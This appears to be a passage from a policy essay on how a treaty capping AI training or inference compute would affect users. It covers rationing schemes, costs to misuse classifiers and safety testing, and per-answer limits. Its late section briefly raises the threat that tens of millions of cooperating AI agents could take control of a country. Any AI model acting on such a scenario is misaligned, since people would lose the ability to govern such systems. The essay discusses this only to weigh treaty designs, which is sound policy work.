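Epoch AI uses the same contrast to explain why AI has increasing returns to scale. Developers train a frontier model on tens of thousands of GPUs, but each running copy needs only a few dozen, so they can justify spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend on training one person. More chips then help twice, by running more copies and by making each copy better. A treaty would reverse this. The table shows how many equally good answers the example service could give each day, at three exchange rates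 between training and inference:

| What the treaty halves | Rate of 1.0 | Rate of 1.16 | Rate of 1.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Inference compute | 500 million | 500 million | 500 million |
| The training cap | 500 million | 450 million | 380 million |
| Both | 250 million | 220 million | 190 million |

On these figures, users lose at least as much from a halved training cap as from halved inference compute. This weakens the argument that only training should be limited because it happens once and users would hardly notice the limit. The example developer already uses 73 times as much compute on a year of answers as on training, so for each FLOP of training that the halved cap forbids, it would need about 150 to 240 FLOP of extra inference over the year to keep its answers as good. In practice, it would probably still give a billion answers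 and let each be slightly worse.

A cap on new training leaves existing models running, so customers lose improvements they might have had. But an inference limit can take away answers they get today, and someone has to decide which customers lose them.

### Who uses the compute now

ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, and Google's Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. Compute is already scarce. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI find that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, according to *The Epoch Brief* of June 2026, so even a budget fixed at today's level would soon restrict use.

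Anthropic, a leading developer, spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to the filing for its stock-market listing. Most of that went to research and development (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Serving tokens to customers cost $2.4 billion, or 27% of the total (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Moving another 27% of the total from research to customers would roughly double the compute spent on serving them.

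A training cap alone would not free much compute. Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small share of research compute spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest could still go to experiments under the cap.

Use is also very concentrated. In the year to September 2026, about 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000, and together they accounted for 74% of its revenue, according to Sacra. The rest came from about 40 million smaller customers. The large customers averaged $2.2 million each and the small ones about $230. The five largest accounts provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so use of ChatGPT is probably spread more evenly.

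One account can serve many people, though. The consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, and software companies build the model into products with their own users. A cut to one large account could affect more people than a cut to 100,000 small ones.

Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If a budget covered only these companies, some of their customers would go elsewhere. Extending it to everyone would also restrict a great deal of computing unrelated to frontier models.

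### Who loses under each way of rationing

Suppose the example service had customers like Anthropic's, and that the number of answers each received was in proportion to what they paid. Large customers would get 740 million answers a day and small customers 260 million, or 6.5 each. The table shows what happens when a treaty halves the total, in millions of answers a day:

| How the company shares out the rest | Large customers | Small customers |
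| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the limit | 740 | 260 |
| Same percentage cut for everyone | 370 | 130 |
| Quota that spares small accounts | 240 | 260 |
| Higher price, small customers more sensitive | 444 | 56 |
| Higher price, large customers more sensitive | 306 | 194 |
| Large contracts served first | 500 | 0 |

The two price rows use invented figures. In both, doubling the price cuts use by 29% in the less sensitive group and by 65% in the more sensitive group. If small customers are the more sensitive group, the price has to rise 2.8-fold to halve total demand, and small customers lose nearly four fifths of their answers. The company would then take in 39% more revenue while doing half the work. A treaty that allocated compute by price should therefore auction the allowances or tax use, so that the companies it was meant to restrain didn't keep all of the gain.

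Quotas affect heavy users most. In November 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek limited free use of its chatbot because it was short of compute. Some people reached the daily limit in under two hours. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) reports that the company also shortened the longest text a user could enter and stopped people from resuming long conversations after a week or less. People who ask occasional questions may notice little, but those who use the chatbot to revise papers or organise long documents lose far more. One said he would gladly pay, but DeepSeek had no paid plan for the app. Quotas can also tighten without notice, and TechRadar's *‘It is unacceptable’* reports that this happened to subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan after the December reset.

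A company can instead turn away new customers. When demand for GPT-6 Astra exceeded OpenAI's capacity in September 2026, the company paused new sign-ups for its $200-a-month plan, which allows 20 times the use of the $20 plan, but left existing subscribers alone (Osmonbekov, 2026, *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*). This method is easy to administer and upsets few current customers, so companies would probably try it first under a treaty too. Pausing sign-ups shuts out people who haven't yet joined, including most people in countries where few use AI now.

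Queues work only for temporary shortages. If people ask for a billion answers a day and the service can write 500 million, the backlog grows by 500 million a day, and after a week a new request waits a week. The queue stops growing only when enough people give up. Anthropic already gives a discount on batch jobs that can wait, which fills hours when chips would otherwise be idle. The discount would help under a limit on the number of chips but not under a budget in FLOP, because an answer written at night uses as much of the budget as one written at noon.

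The remaining method is a list of priority uses, such as hospitals and emergency services. If those uses took 100 million of the billion answers and kept them all, everyone else's share would fall from 900 million to 400 million, a cut of 56% instead of 50%. Each addition to the list deepens the cut for everyone else and gives them a stronger reason to apply.

Shorter answers would spread the loss more thinly across users. By the formula for the safety margin, halving the reasoning behind an answer is like cutting the model's training to between 55% and 61% of what it was. That loss is modest, but it would fall unevenly. In his essay on inference scaling, Ord suggests that extra inference helps most with tasks that require methodical reasoning or take people a long time. A student checking a date would lose nothing, while an engineer tracing a fault through a large program might not get the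 answer at all.

### Filters, safety tests and defence

Some inference protects people by checking the rest for misuse. In Dean and Larsen's example company, the classifiers that do this take 4% of the compute, about a fifth as much as serving customers. For the example developer, that means 49,000 H100-equivalents for the classifiers and 234,000 for serving customers.

If a treaty halved the total number of chips that serve customers and run checks, 141,500 would remain. With the checks kept in proportion, 117,000 of those chips would serve customers. If the company dropped the checks, all 141,500 could serve customers, and it could sell 21% more answers. A tight budget therefore gives companies a reason to weaken the safeguards that a treaty needs, unless the budget counts those safeguards separately.

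The checks partly offset what they take from users. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Under a binding budget, removing such customers would free their share of the compute for others, some 50 to 70 million answers a day in the example. Not all of these customers were dangerous, since a breach of commercial terms can be minor.

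An exemption for monitoring would be easier to police than most. In Dean and Larsen's scheme, the log entry for each monitoring job points to the work it monitors. Inspectors could exempt only jobs with such a link, up to a set share of the compute used by the monitored work. Without these conditions, a company could exempt a research agent by labeling it a monitor.

Safety testing also needs heavy inference, because testers have to exceed the limits to find out what a model can do for someone who ignores them. The test described earlier, with a million tries at each of 500 problems, takes 10^24 FLOP. That is half a day of the example service's compute, or a full day's if a treaty has halved it. MIRI's exemption for safety evaluations covers only training runs, so a treaty that limited inference would need a separate exemption for safety testing.

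A per-answer limit may harm defensive security more than any other use. Anthropic sells a tool, Claude Security, that examines a company's code for vulnerabilities and proposes fixes. If a model finds a particular flaw on 1% of its tries and a perfect checker confirms it, a defender legally limited to 100 tries would find the flaw 63% of the time. An attacker who ignores the limit and makes 1,000 tries with an open-weight model on private chips would find it almost every time.

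### Limits that few users would reach

How much users lose depends on how tight the limit is. Suppose a treaty allowed 10 million tokens per answer, a thousand times the ordinary amount. At the $20 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5, an ordinary answer would cost 20 cents and one at the limit would cost $200, ten times the price of a monthly Claude Pro subscription. Very few people pay that much for one answer, so almost nobody using a chatbot would notice the limit.

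The limit would begin to matter for agents. At the rate GPT-5 used tokens on software tasks, 10 million tokens would cover work that takes a person between one and twelve days. Companies now give agents jobs of that length. Anthropic's search for new enzyme systems used more than 20 times the limit, so a laboratory planning similar work would need permission or have to divide it up. But the loss falls on a small number of well-funded organisations that could apply for an exemption.

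A per-answer limit might make access more equal. For a while, anyone could use the best AI system in the world for a dollar a day. Ord compares this with Andy Warhol's remark that the president and a man on the street corner drink the same Coca-Cola, and argues that scaling inference ends this equality because people with more money can buy better answers. OpenAI was charging ten times as much for the version that used the most compute. Preserving wealthier users' advantage is a weak reason to reject a per-answer limit.

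But a limit on customers alone wouldn't address Ord's greater concern in the 80,000 Hours interview, that the company itself, or the government of the country where it is based, will run a model at a million times the usual inference for its own purposes. Outsiders might not learn what the model could do, so Ord wants governments to demand more transparency about the capabilities of internal models. A per-answer limit that exempted the developer's own work would widen the gap between the company and its customers, since only the company could get the best answers.

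The losses under a total budget should also shrink over time. The cost of an answer of a given quality now falls five- to tenfold a year. The compute it needs falls more slowly, because part of the drop in cost comes from cheaper chips, and a training cap would slow it further. If compute fell as fast as cost, a halved budget would produce as many equally good answers as before within four to five months, so the actual recovery would take longer. Demand would also keep growing. Still, a budget that seemed harsh at first might be tolerable two years later.

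### If the danger is the number of copies

Some people think the number of running copies is itself the danger, either because they could displace workers quickly or because they could act together. On this view, the limit is partly meant to reduce the number of answers users get. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that wider deployment needs more compute and is likely to have more impact, both beneficial and harmful, and a limit on total compute can't separate the benefits from the harms.

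According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the AI memory chips shipped through 2027 could run at once between 33 million and 171 million agents based on frontier models, or billions based on efficient open models.

With numbers this large, halving the compute does very little. The change is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate, and a stock of chips that grows 3.3-fold a year makes up for it in about seven months. To keep the number of copies low, a limit would have to cut inference by a factor of perhaps 10 or 100 and stay fixed while the stock grew. At a factor of 100, the example service would give 10 million answers a day instead of a billion. Someone who believes that tens of millions of cooperating agents could take control of a country would accept that loss. But the case for a limit depends on that belief, because a moderate cut would take a lot from users and barely reduce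 the danger.

### What two proposals protect

Under MIRI's draft, models made before the agreement stay in use, even those trained with a hundred times the compute the cap allows, and nothing limits how many answers they produce. Very little would change for most customers on the first day, and more chips could continue to make the service larger and cheaper. But customers would lose out on better models. MIRI acknowledges that too low a cap "would leave a huge amount of value on the table" and says it aims to let the world have the most advanced AI that doesn't substantially increase the risk of catastrophe. It also notes that someone worried mainly about job losses might want a cap so low that nobody ever trains a model better than the existing ones.

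Dean and Larsen's proposal would give customers more compute than they have now by moving it out of capabilities research. The gain may be smaller than in their example, where a company raises customers' share of its compute from 19% to 51%. Anthropic spends 27% of its compute budget on serving customers, so a move to 51% would give them 1.9 times as much compute instead of 2.7 times, if compute is proportional to spending. That is still a large increase during a shortage, and prices would probably fall. In exchange, customers would get slower improvement in the models.

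The proposal also scales up the misuse classifiers along with the service, so they would still use about a fifth of the compute that serves customers. MIRI's draft has no such provision, so operators of older models could expand their services without expanding the classifiers.
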